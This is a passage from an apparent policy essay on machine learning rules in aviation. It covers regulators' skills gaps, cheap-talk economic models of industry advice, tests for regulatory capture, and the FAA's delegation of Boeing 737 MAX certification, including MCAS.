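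Skills matter more than headcount for rule-writing, and the FAA has a long-standing problem with skills gaps. *Aviation Safety* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FAA did not regularly assess which skills its inspectors and engineers lacked. It also warned that more than half of them would be eligible to retire by 2025, though staff in safety-critical posts have recently retired at an average age of 66 rather than as soon as they qualify. In a letter to the Department of Transportation, GAO (2026) wrote that the department still had not consistently assessed and addressed skills gaps in mission-critical posts.

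The FAA lists machine learning, neural networks and machine vision among its staffing challenges, but does not say how many of its staff understand them. The average recruit to its safety organisation is 46, so probably left university about a decade before modern neural networks became widespread. To compete with industry, the agency offers $10,000 to some recruits who move more than 100 miles, and $25,000 to some who take posts in places where it struggles to recruit. All the cash payments it lists are for inspectors, and it is still considering incentives for other skills in high demand.

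EASA is smaller but growing. Its *Statement of revenue and expenditure for the 2026 financial year* (2026) provides for 700 posts, up from 685 in 2025, plus 106 contract staff and 24 experts on loan from national authorities. Posts at AD 5, the lowest administrator grade, rose from 33 to 44. EASA's *Update on previous vacancies* (2026) lists an avionics expert at AD 5 and an air traffic management expert at AD 6. EASA extended the deadline once for the first post and twice for the second. Extensions can have many causes, but an experienced machine learning engineer at a large manufacturer would probably have to accept a junior grade to join the agency.

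These figures show that both authorities would struggle to hire hundreds of specialists, but either might still be able to hire twenty, which might be enough to write rules on one technology. The FAA filled the post of chief scientific adviser on AI in 2022. According to a timeline from Pham, who holds the post, FAA staff reviewed a draft of the agency's roadmap in September 2023 and discussed it with industry in October. Pham also said that EASA's earlier work, and the industry's response to it, informed the roadmap. Regulators can thus learn from one another and write a first draft themselves, although a roadmap of broad principles takes far less technical knowledge than a standard.

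Citing the shortage as a reason for joint drafting is also somewhat circular. Legislatures decide how much to spend on regulators' staff, and they will feel less pressure to spend more if manufacturers supply the expertise free. Regulators will be unable to keep up for the next few years, but that is a poor basis for a permanent arrangement.

### What a firm's advice is worth

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a firm has shared what it knows, because they would need the same knowledge to check. Economists have instead asked when a decision-maker can believe an adviser who has its own interests. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled an informed adviser who sends a message to a decision-maker with partly different aims. Economists call this "cheap talk" because the message costs nothing to send and the decision-maker cannot check it.

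Suppose that a regulator has to decide how much error to tolerate in a neural network. Call the right tolerance ω. It could be anywhere between 0, the strictest value that might turn out to be right, and 1, the most lenient, and every value is equally likely. The firm has tested the network and knows ω, but the regulator does not. The regulator wants to set a tolerance a equal to ω. The firm would save money under a more lenient rule and wants ω + b, where b measures the conflict between them. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the rule and the one it wanted:

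regulator's loss = (a − ω)²

firm's loss = (a − ω − b)²

The firm cannot credibly report the exact value. If the regulator believed its reports, the firm would report ω + b. If the regulator expected this and subtracted b, the firm would add 2b, and so on. But a vague report can be credible, because a firm that exaggerates must report the next category, which may lead to a rule more lenient than even the firm wants.

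Such categories are stable only if a firm on the boundary between two of them finds the resulting rules equally good. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact solution for this version of the model, in which each category is longer than the one below it by 4b.

With b = 0.05, each category is 0.2 longer than the last, so at most three fit in a total length of 1. If the first has length x, then x + (x + 0.2) + (x + 0.4) = 1, so x is about 0.133. Four would not fit because, even if the first had almost no length, the others would need 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2.

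| Firm's message | Range of the right tolerance | Rule the regulator sets |
|---|---|---|
| "Strict" | 0 to 0.133 | 0.067 |
| "Moderate" | 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.300 |
| "Lenient" | 0.467 to 1 | 0.733 |

The regulator sets the midpoint each time, as its best guess. A firm that knows the right value is 0.133 wants 0.183. That is 0.117 away from both 0.067 and 0.300, so the firm gains nothing by exaggerating.

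Within a category of length ℓ, the regulator's average squared error is ℓ²/12, and the right value falls in that category with probability ℓ. The expected loss is therefore

(0.133³ + 0.333³ + 0.533³) / 12 ≈ 0.016

With no information, the regulator would choose 0.5 and expect to lose 1/12, or about 0.083. Advice from a mildly biased firm therefore removes about four-fifths of the loss, even though the regulator knows the firm wants a laxer rule and cannot verify what the firm says.

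The "strict" category covers about an eighth of the range, while "lenient" covers more than half. A regulator therefore learns more when a manufacturer admits that a problem needs a strict rule than when it says a lenient one will do. This is one reason to take the industry's Statement of Concerns seriously, at least where it describes weaknesses in the technology the industry wants to sell.

The regulator allows for the firm's bias, so the rules are not too lenient on average. The average rule is 0.5, the same as the average right value. But the bias still makes some rules too strict and others too lax. These results hold only if the regulator knows the size of the bias, b. A regulator that assumed the firm shared its interests would believe exaggerated reports and set lenient rules, which is one way regulatory capture can happen without anyone intending it.

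With a larger conflict, the firm's advice becomes useless. At b = 0.3, the second category would have to be 1.2 longer than the first, which is impossible on a range of length 1. The regulator therefore learns nothing and loses 0.083, as it does for any b of 0.25 or more.

### Letting the firm decide

The regulator could also let the firm choose the tolerance. The firm would always choose ω + b, even where this is above 1, so the regulator would always lose b². At b = 0.05 the loss is 0.0025, less than a sixth of its loss with advice.

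| Conflict, b | Most categories possible | Regulator's loss with advice | Regulator's loss if the firm decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.27 | 1 (no information) | 0.083 | 0.073 |
| 0.30 | 1 (no information) | 0.083 | 0.090 |

In this example, letting the firm decide is better than asking for its advice whenever that advice would contain any information. It is worse than the regulator deciding uninformed only when b exceeds about 0.29. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed more generally that a decision-maker does better by handing over the decision than by asking for advice, as long as the conflict is not too large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. Dessein calls this "delegation", but it means handing over the choice of the rule, not the compliance checks that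 Boeing's staff carry out under ODA.

The result is hard to apply to co-development, because the regulator works on the text and keeps the power to refuse it, which is neither handing over the decision nor merely asking for advice. Dessein also found that keeping a veto typically leaves the decision-maker worse off unless the conflict is extreme. A firm that expects a veto has reason to propose what the regulator will accept, so some of the firm's information is lost.

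Another model suggests that a veto may make no difference. In *Accept or Reject*, a decision-maker advised by an expert can only approve or refuse a project, much as an authority does when a committee sends it a finished standard. If the decision-maker has no information of its own, following the expert's recommendation leads to the same outcome as letting the expert decide, and a more biased expert gets more bad projects approved. The legal power to refuse ED-324 / ARP6983 would then protect the public only to the extent that EASA and the FAA could identify any flaws in the standard themselves.

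None of this is a good reason to let manufacturers set the rules. American agencies are not allowed to leave the acceptable level of risk to a standards body. In the model, a rule that is slightly too lax is also no worse than one that is slightly too strict, but in aviation a lax rule may kill people, while an overly strict one costs money. When the firm decides, every error makes the rule too lax. A regulator that worries more about lax rules than strict ones should therefore delegate less than these figures suggest.

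*Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* identifies a further exception. For some degrees of conflict, a minister can do better by hearing from a junior official through a senior one with the opposite bias than by letting the junior decide. The senior official's filtering of the information makes it safer for the junior to be frank. A pilots' representative who chaired an industry drafting group might play a similar role, but only if they knew enough about the technology to question what the engineers reported.

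### Tests, evidence, rivals and reputation

Real regulators can run their own tests. If a published test halved the range in which the right tolerance could lie, a regulator deciding alone would lose 0.021 instead of 0.083. If it also took advice from a firm with b = 0.05, it would lose about 0.008, half as much as with advice alone. If its tests narrowed the range to a sixth of its original width, the regulator would lose 0.0023 by deciding alone, slightly less than by letting the firm decide, and the firm's unchecked advice would add nothing. In-house expertise therefore makes advice more useful at first and eventually replaces it.

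Firms can also supply evidence that a regulator can check, such as a dataset or a test that the regulator's staff can rerun. This is the most important difference between the model and certification. If a regulator knows that a firm has a certain test result and could easily disclose it, the regulator can treat silence as bad news, so the firm has reason to disclose all but the worst results. But regulators often do not know which tests a firm has run. A company could give EASA accurate test results from clear weather without mentioning that it had also tested in fog.

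Consulting several firms helps if their interests differ. A company selling conventional systems has reason to point out weaknesses in a competitor's neural network. But all manufacturers gain if the required evidence is cheaper to produce, so rivals may exaggerate in the same direction on that question. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, also found that adding advisers can leave the decision-maker worse off when disclosing evidence is costly, because each adviser may disclose less when others are expected to disclose more. In a standards committee, every firm that has seen the same embarrassing failure might wait for another to report it.

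The number of parties who receive the advice may also matter. In *Decentralized Advice*, Feddersen and Gradwohl studied advisers who each hold a different piece of the relevant information. Their unverifiable advice conveys none of that information to a single recipient, but can convey all of it when there are several recipients. They apply this result to how open advisory committees should be. The result offers some support for a committee in which EASA, the FAA and Brazil's ANAC all hear the same engineers, and for letting airlines and pilots hear them too. However, the committee's members also exchange data, which the model excludes.

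Manufacturers and regulators deal with each other for decades, so a firm that lies risks its reputation. A regulator might threaten to ignore any firm it caught lying. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, argue that such threats are weak, because after a lie both sides would rather repair the relationship than carry on without communicating. In their model, lasting honesty requires the decision-maker to choose something between its own preference and the expert's. A regulator that wanted frank advice year after year would therefore have to accept rules slightly laxer than it thought best, and outsiders would struggle to distinguish this from capture.

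The model also assumes that the truth becomes known after each round and that the expert is the only source of information. A fault that causes one accident in a hundred million flight hours may stay hidden until long after the engineers who wrote the rule have retired. Boeing also withheld information about the 737 MAX from the FAA despite their long relationship.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues review laboratory experiments on cheap talk and report that people often reveal more than the theory predicts, though they reveal less as their interests diverge. Engineers on a standards committee may also care about their professional reputation and about safety for its own sake. Still, laboratory games are weak evidence of what a company will disclose when a costly aircraft programme depends on the answer.

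### From advice to joint drafting

Even if all four premises were true, they would only show that regulators need information from firms. A regulator can get that information while leaving the drafting to its own staff. It can demand test data as a condition of approval, study a prototype with its maker, or publish its own draft and invite comments.

The most plausible advantage of joint drafting over written consultation is that mistakes can be corrected faster. An engineer from Thales or Airbus can explain in a meeting that a clause would require evidence nobody can produce, and a regulator's engineer can ask to be shown why before the wording is settled. In a written consultation, the same exchange might take a year. The drawback is that firms help decide which questions the text addresses, and a regulator with few specialists may not notice an omission.

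The case for joint drafting is therefore good for clauses where a firm can give the regulator something to rerun, such as a comparison of a model's outputs before and after it is converted to run on avionics hardware. The case is poor for clauses that set how much error to tolerate, because the firm has the most to gain from a lenient answer and the regulator may have nothing to check that answer against.

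## Regulatory capture: what it is and how to tell it has happened

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry, through its own action or influence, steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. If a standards committee tolerates too much error in a neural network, the manufacturers may have bent the rule to suit themselves, or the whole committee may have made an honest mistake, which would not be capture. The published text would look the same in both cases, so it can't show which one happened.

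Influence alone is not capture either. If a manufacturer's engineer persuades EASA to drop a test that detects nothing, the rule changes but no one is harmed. A regulator and a firm may also agree for separate reasons, as EASA and the ED-324 committee may have done when both kept machine learning out of the two highest assurance levels. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), likewise count a policy outcome as capture only if companies had a part in it and it goes against the public interest.

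Scholars disagree about whether capture has to be deliberate. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, require "intent and action" by the industry, while Wei and colleagues require only that its influence produced the harmful outcome. The difference matters for standards committees because engineers who sincerely share their employers' outlook could write a lax rule that no firm had planned, and it would put passengers at the same risk as a planned one. It therefore makes sense to call a lax rule captured if industry influence caused it, and to require separate evidence for any claim of bad intent.

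### How firms could capture a regulator

The best-known version of the idea comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in his 1971 essay "The Theory of Economic Regulation" that industries generally acquire regulation and benefit most from it. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the essay. The classic examples were state limits on the weight of trucks and licences for occupations. An industry that captures regulation wants more of it, because the rules keep competitors out.

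Stigler also proposed inferring a rule's true purpose from its effects. Carpenter and Moss object that every regulation benefits somebody, so a search for winners will always find some. An essay in ProMarket puts overclaiming first among the five main weaknesses of Stigler's article.

Recent allegations of capture mostly concern rules that are too weak. Carpenter and Moss call it "corrosive capture" when firms get regulation written, applied or enforced less strictly than the public interest requires. In aviation, capture could make rules either too strict or too weak. Established manufacturers might favour expensive evidence requirements that a start-up could not afford. But a weaker data requirement would save every firm on the committee money, so they would find it easier to agree on one.

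Laffont and Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991) models capture as a problem between a legislature, its agency and the regulated firm. The agency knows more about the firm than the legislature does, and the firm can reward it for withholding what it knows. Suppose a service costs a firm either $6 million or $10 million a year to provide. The legislature cannot tell which, so it lets the firm charge $10 million, and a firm with the lower cost keeps the $4 million difference.

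If the agency discovers the lower cost, its silence is worth up to $4 million to the firm. Favours such as a future job may be worth less to officials than they cost the firm, say 50 cents for every dollar the firm spends. Congress must then make an honest report worth at least $2 million to the officials, or reduce the $4 million at stake. Laffont and Tirole conclude that Congress should reduce the stakes. It can do this by letting the firm keep less of any saving, although the firm then has less reason to cut its costs.

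Laffont and Tirole also found that an interest group has more power when it gains from regulation in which the industry knows much more than Congress. In certification, the hidden fact is more likely to be how often a network fails than what it costs, but the same reasoning applies. Collusion is easiest where only the authority and the applicant know the facts, as with an FAA issue paper that nobody else has read.

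Officials can be captured without expecting any reward. In a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, the legal scholar James Kwak describes "cultural capture", in which regulators absorb the industry's assumptions and vocabulary, perhaps without noticing. Wei and colleagues, drawing partly on Kwak, list three routes: officials identify with the industry, share social networks with people in it, or defer to its status. An FAA engineer who spends years in committee meetings with manufacturers is exposed to all three. But the engineer also learns the technology in those meetings, so an outsider would struggle to tell which of the resulting opinions came from evidence and which came from spending time with manufacturers.

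According to Wendy Wagner's theory of "information capture", participants with ample resources gain an advantage by submitting large volumes of technical information (summarised in Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*). The 1,800 comments on the first ED-324 ballot could overwhelm an authority with few specialists. But the number alone is not evidence of capture, because careful readers who disagreed with one another would also have produced many comments.

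### A test, applied to an invented case

Carpenter and Moss expect anyone who alleges capture to supply three things:

1. A statement of the public interest, specific enough for others to challenge and perhaps refute.
2. A shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Industry action, taken with intent, that could plausibly have caused a substantial part of the shift.

A firm's motive is not enough, and neither is the fact that it gained. The invented case below shows why.

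A committee's draft standard for cameras that find runways requires a network to process, without error, 3,000 independent test images taken in fog. By the rule of 3/n, passing would show with 95% confidence that the error rate in fog is at most about 1 in 1,000. The committee then cuts the requirement to 300 images, so passing would show only that the rate is at most about 1 in 100.

Suppose first that the authority has published a safety analysis that allows at most 1 undetected error per 1,000 images in fog, and that nothing else on the aircraft would catch the camera's mistakes. Three manufacturers have found in private tests that their networks get 1 image in 200 wrong, five times the limit. Such a network has almost no chance of passing the original test, but its chance of passing the new one is 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 22%. The manufacturers agree by email to tell the committee that nobody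 can collect 3,000 independent images in fog, although each already has more than that. The minutes record this claim as the only reason for the change, and the authority adopts the standard.

This is capture because the safety analysis states the public interest, the new number departs from it, and the emails and minutes connect the departure to the manufacturers. One clause would not show that the authority as a whole was captured, because Carpenter and Moss reserve the word for regulation that industry diverts "consistently or repeatedly".

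Now suppose the same manufacturers ask for the same cut and save the same amount of money, but the aircraft also compares the camera's answer with satellite navigation. The authority's staff rerun the manufacturers' tests and confirm that this comparison catches at least nine in ten of the camera's errors in fog. Even if the camera gets 1 image in 100 wrong, at most 1 image in 1,000 then leads to an undetected error, which is within the authority's limit. The manufacturers lobbied for the change and profited from it, but there was no capture, because the rule still protects passengers as well as the safety analysis requires.

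The same change could also result from a simple error, such as a misplaced decimal point that nobody on the committee noticed. The rule would then move away from the public interest without any push from industry. An outsider who compared the two drafts would see 3,000 become 300 whatever the cause. To identify the cause, the outsider would need the safety analysis, the test results and a record of who argued for what. SAE's minutes don't link members to companies, so that record would be hard to reconstruct.

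Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, regulation does less good than it could but is still better than none. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or with a completely new system. The 300-image rule would probably be weakly captured, since it would still stop a network that got 1 image in 20 wrong. In the conclusion to the same book, they write that most regulatory systems, and perhaps all, are weakly captured, and they suspect that strong capture is far less common. This fits their view that captured regulation should usually be repaired rather than abolished. But their claim about weak capture is much broader than anything their test has established.

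### What studies of industry influence have found

Much of the statistical research concerns "notice and comment", the American form of public consultation. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2006) studied more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that business comments influenced the final rules but other comments did not. Business influence also grew as businesses supplied a larger share of the comments.

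The result is good evidence of unequal influence, but it does not establish capture, because the study compared rules with what commenters wanted, not with a measure of the public interest. Businesses may have won some arguments because they had better information. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) officials, who valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations.

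Later work makes the influence of comments look weaker. Love examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments that they rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love's explanation, as Tran and colleagues report it, is that citing them helps a rule survive in court. The fact that an agency often mentions a company in its reasoning is therefore poor evidence that the company got its way.

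Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, studied individual obligations, such as a deadline or a reporting duty, rather than whole rules. They used AI tools to match 70,075 comments to obligations in EPA proposals, and checked samples by hand. The agency revised 69.0% of the obligations addressed by five or more commenters, compared with 51.5% of the rest. This could be because controversial rules attract more comments and also change more. Within the same rulemaking, the odds of revision were 1.54 times as high for the heavily discussed obligations (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 2.87), so there may be no effect.

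Most of the revisions changed obligations that nobody had commented on. The EPA may have changed its mind on its own, or someone may have persuaded it in private, and the comment records cannot show which. The problem is worse for jointly written rules, because manufacturers can influence the text before there is a proposal to comment on.

Tran and colleagues looked for signs of information capture in 2,664 comments on 40 US proposals and requests for information about AI. Universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses in comments of the same length, and universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. This is not what we would expect if companies were overwhelming agencies with technical literature. Thirty-eight commenters, from several types of organisation, accounted for 55% of self-citations.

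Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture. That seems right for comments, though citations are an imperfect measure of technical volume because a company can fill pages with its own test data without citing anything. The study also did not measure what happened to the rules or what companies told officials in meetings.

The largest study of private standard-setting covers bodies more like SAE and EUROCAE. The political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli surveyed more than 2,000 firms and conducted over 200 interviews about three bodies: the International Accounting Standards Board, the International Electrotechnical Commission and the International Organization for Standardization. The last two together produce 85% of international product standards. In *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011), a summary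 of the work in The Regulatory Review, they report that standard-setting is highly political even though the participants argue in technical language.

Büthe and Mattli found that the winners heard about the agenda early and presented a united position. Both advantages depended on how well their national standards organisations passed on information and reconciled their members' interests, and the size of a country's economy did not explain who won. American interests therefore tended to prevail in financial reporting and European interests in product standards. A company that can send an engineer to every plenary of the ED-324 committee has the same kind of advantage, while a passengers' association that first sees the draft in a 45-day consultation has neither early notice nor time to organise. But Büthe and Mattli mainly explain why some firms beat others, and passengers lose nothing when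 a European method is chosen over an equally safe American one.

People also often suspect capture when staff move between regulators and the firms they regulate, a pattern known as the "revolving door". Carpenter and Moss describe a telecommunications commissioner who cast a pivotal vote in a series of industry-friendly decisions and left just over a year later to become a vice-president at a regulated company. They consider capture plausible in such cases but unproven. To test for it, a researcher would have to compare officials who later joined a firm with colleagues who handled similar decisions and stayed. Without that comparison, the researcher couldn't rule out that firms hire officials who already agreed with them or who are good at their jobs.

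In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews on US AI policy with researchers, current and former congressional staff, and members of think tanks and advocacy groups. When asked about the revolving door, the experts disagreed about how much it mattered. They were more concerned about agenda-setting, meaning industry's power to decide which problems officials discuss. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, and industry influence over academic research in 10. Most of the experts feared that capture would produce weak rules or none, and only three discussed using regulation to affect competition.

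Most of the interviewees also did not think that US policy was already captured. This is notable because the researchers had not approached anyone working for a developer of general-purpose AI, so the interviewees had no obvious reason to defend the industry. The counts of how many interviewees considered each mechanism relevant deserve less weight, because the interviewer showed them a table of possible mechanisms before asking.

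*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius et al., 2026) urges policymakers to treat capture by AI companies as an emergency. The researchers sorted alleged tactics into 27 mechanisms and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. The list is useful for knowing what to look for, but it does not by itself show that there is an emergency, because the researchers did not try to measure how much capture occurs, and a tactic that a journalist reports may have failed.

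### Why proof is rare, and what follows

Sceptics have good reason to complain about loose accusations of capture. Engstrom (2013), in *Corralling Capture*, calls the idea "much-abused" and asks for stricter definitions. One of the most quoted pieces of evidence for capture is an 1892 letter from Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general. Olney advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law regulating railways, predicting that its commission would come to adopt "the business and railroad view of things". Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter records one interested observer's prediction and does not show that it came true.

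Carpenter and Moss's best candidate for a proven case of capture is the defunct Civil Aeronautics Board. The board controlled which airlines could enter the US market, and critics accused it of running a cartel for the existing ones. Yet even here, Carpenter and Moss find no conclusive proof that the airlines' actions caused the policy. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review in The New Rambler, calls their definition "exceptionally demanding", mainly because people disagree about what the public interest is. Experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues named 14 different goals for AI regulation. The public interest is easier to define in aviation, where the FAA and EASA have already published limits on how often a catastrophic failure may occur.

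Accusations of capture can also serve private interests. Wei and colleagues question whether some companies that make them are sincere, and Carpenter and Moss note that people who allege capture often go on to demand deregulation. Excluding manufacturers would not free a regulator from pressure either. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that many professions whose livelihoods AI threatens would try to sway a central AI regulator. A pilots' union, for example, wants to protect its members' jobs as well as passengers. A regulator that excluded manufacturers would also lose their advice, which is useful even when mildly biased, as long as the regulator allows for the bias.

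The sceptics are less convincing if they treat the lack of proof as evidence that the risk is small. Carpenter and Moss admit that their test may miss real cases, and firms that capture a rule competently will leave few incriminating emails. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists three conditions that make capture more likely: rapid innovation, an information gap between industry and regulator, and concentrated resources. All three apply to machine learning in aviation. Because of that risk, an authority can reasonably ask committee members to disclose their employers and test results without first proving that anyone has abused the process. Accusations about a particular rule or authority do need proof, including those that followed the 737 MAX crashes.

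The public evidence on the machine learning rules, such as Daedalean's work with EASA and industry's leadership of the ED-324 committee, shows that firms had the access and motive to influence the rules, but not that capture occurred. Nobody has yet identified a clause that these firms moved away from a stated safety goal, and a captured authority would probably not have banned the most critical uses. However, so little of the drafting is public that outsiders would probably have missed such a clause even if one existed.

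## What was delegated on the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated for 18 months. Their report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), described the FAA's poor oversight as "the pernicious result of regulatory capture". Boeing employees had approved much of the design on the FAA's behalf, so the crashes are mainly evidence about delegated checking, though manufacturers had also helped to shape the rules on delegation.

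### How Boeing employees came to act for the FAA

The FAA has delegated certification work to people outside the agency for more than half a century. In 2003 Congress told it to develop certificates for whole design organisations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Delegation of Federal Aviation Administration Certification Authorities to Aviation Manufacturers*. An advisory committee with industry members had also recommended delegating more to organisations. The FAA issued the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) rule in 2005 and finished implementing it in 2009. The rule merged several older programmes, let companies take on more kinds of task and made more companies eligible. It also gave the FAA less say over which individuals did the work.

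Under ODA, the FAA authorises the company, and a unit of the company's employees then acts for the FAA. During the MAX's certification these employees were known as authorised representatives. The process has four main steps:

1. The FAA decides which certification plans to keep and which to delegate. Each plan covers part of the design.
2. Boeing's engineers produce tests and analyses to show that the design complies with the rules.
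3. An FAA engineer judges the evidence for a plan that the FAA has kept. An authorised representative judges it for a delegated plan.
4. The FAA reviews the representatives' work, concentrating on the greatest risks, and issues the certificate if the aircraft meets the standards.

The FAA intended to delegate designs that were well understood or low-risk, and to stay directly involved in anything new or critical to safety. ODA also covers certificates for individual aircraft as they leave the factory. In July 2026, the FAA allowed Boeing to resume issuing these certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787 aeroplanes (FAA, 2026).

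Manufacturers continued to influence the programme after 2005. A 2012 law required the FAA to work with industry on problems in certification, and the agency set up a committee to do so. Its co-chairs were Ali Bahrami, who managed the FAA's office for large aeroplanes, and Christine Thompson, an adviser in Boeing's ODA. A Boeing employee therefore helped to advise the FAA on how far to rely on companies such as Boeing. The FAA used the committee's recommendations to develop initiatives that included expanding ODA.

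In 2015 industry representatives told the GAO that the FAA needed to expand ODA. Unions replied that the agency already had too few people to supervise the existing designees. Unions representing FAA staff repeated the warning in February 2017, a month before the agency approved the MAX. They wrote that it "contradicts human nature" to assume that a company with a large financial incentive will always judge its own compliance correctly.

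Boeing and other companies lobbied for the FAA Reauthorization Act of October 2018, which took delegation further by requiring the FAA to delegate fully every function listed in a company's approved procedures manual, unless a later inspection or investigation showed that safety required a limit. The act also required targets and metrics meant to streamline certification and make it more transparent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cockpit Automation, Flight Systems Complexity, and Aircraft Certification*. It also created a panel to review ODA, made up of safety experts and representatives of manufacturers, ODA holders and FAA unions.

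The 2018 act became law 19 months after the FAA approved the MAX, so it cannot explain the approval. The 2012 committee is more relevant, because the FAA delegated most of the MAX work after receiving the committee's recommendations. But nobody has shown that those recommendations led the FAA to delegate work on any particular part of the aircraft.

### How MCAS became more powerful

Boeing designed the MAX to compete with Airbus's A320neo. The MAX's engines were larger than those of the previous 737 and sat in a different position on the wing, which affected the aircraft's stability in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail.

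MCAS relied on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. The MAX had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS acted on the reading from only one. In 2015 an authorised representative asked whether this made MCAS vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing kept the design.

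MCAS was originally meant for extreme manoeuvres at high speed. In March 2016 Boeing extended it to lower speeds, because the aircraft needed better stall behaviour to meet the certification rules. The stabiliser has less effect at low speed, so Boeing raised the limit on its movement per activation from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. If the pilots corrected the movement and the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS could activate again.

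This design was acceptable only if pilots reacted quickly enough to a false activation. Boeing assumed they would respond within four seconds, the figure in FAA guidance, and on that assumption the failure was less than catastrophic. In its own hazard assessment, Boeing classed the failure as catastrophic if pilots took more than ten seconds, in which case relying on one sensor would break section 25.1309's ban on catastrophic single failures.

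Boeing had reason to doubt the assumption. In November 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. One test cannot establish how long an average crew would need, but a test pilot should be quicker than most, so the result warranted more tests with airline crews. Between 2015 and 2018 Boeing recorded the finding in at least six internal documents, and the House staff found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, airlines or pilots.

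Boeing also limited what others knew about MCAS. At a meeting in June 2013, employees planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system called speed trim. According to the minutes, emphasising MCAS as a new function could mean "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed with the plan.

On 30 March 2016, Mark Forkner, the 737's chief technical pilot, asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. Boeing's managers had approved the more powerful version of MCAS hours earlier. The FAA official who agreed to the request believed MCAS was still as originally designed. It is unclear whether Boeing coordinated the request with the redesign.

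After a test flight that June, an authorised representative raised concerns about faulty sensor readings and about MCAS working against the pilot. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague replied, "I don't think this is safety", but acknowledged that a pilot who fought the system could end up with the stabiliser far out of position.

### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Bali fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to a Lion Air MAX. The sensor gave false readings on the next flight, and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit told the crew to use two switches that cut power to the stabiliser's motor, and they landed safely in Jakarta. The captain wrote up several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches.

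The next morning a different crew flew the same aircraft, operating as Lion Air flight 610. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board.

The FAA ordered airlines to give crews a procedure for handling a stabiliser that moves without command, according to its *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020). In December 2018 the agency estimated that the MAX fleet would have about 15 accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* (2020). The FAA still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on a fix.

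On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 began giving false readings soon after take-off. MCAS activated four times during the six-minute flight, and all 157 people on board died. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

Another safeguard, an alert meant to tell pilots when the two sensors disagreed, did not work on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing discovered this in August 2017, and an authorised representative agreed to postpone the fix until 2020. By the time of the Lion Air crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault. The alert was not legally necessary for safety, but it was part of the design that the FAA had approved.

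Some critics blamed the airlines. Indonesian investigators found that photographs supposedly showing the sensor repair were of a different aircraft, and the Ethiopian first officer had only 207 hours on the 737. Ethiopia's final report in 2022 attributed the crash to MCAS, but American and French investigators objected that it gave too little attention to how the crew flew the aircraft.

Better maintenance or a faster response from the crew might have prevented either crash. That does not excuse the design, because certification has to allow for the crews and repair shops that airlines actually use. Both pilots on the Lion Air flight that crashed had thousands of hours on the 737. On the flight to Jakarta, a different crew recovered only after a third person in the cockpit recognised the problem.

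### What the FAA kept and what it handed over

The Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General (OIG), its internal watchdog, examined the approval in two reports. The first, by the Department of Transportation OIG (2020), set out a timeline of the certification. The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS* gives its figures for the certification plans:

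| Date | Plans delegated to Boeing | Plans kept by the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2013 | 28 of 87 (32%) | 59 |
| November 2016 | 79 of 91 (87%) | 12 |
| March 2017 | 91 of 91 | 0 |

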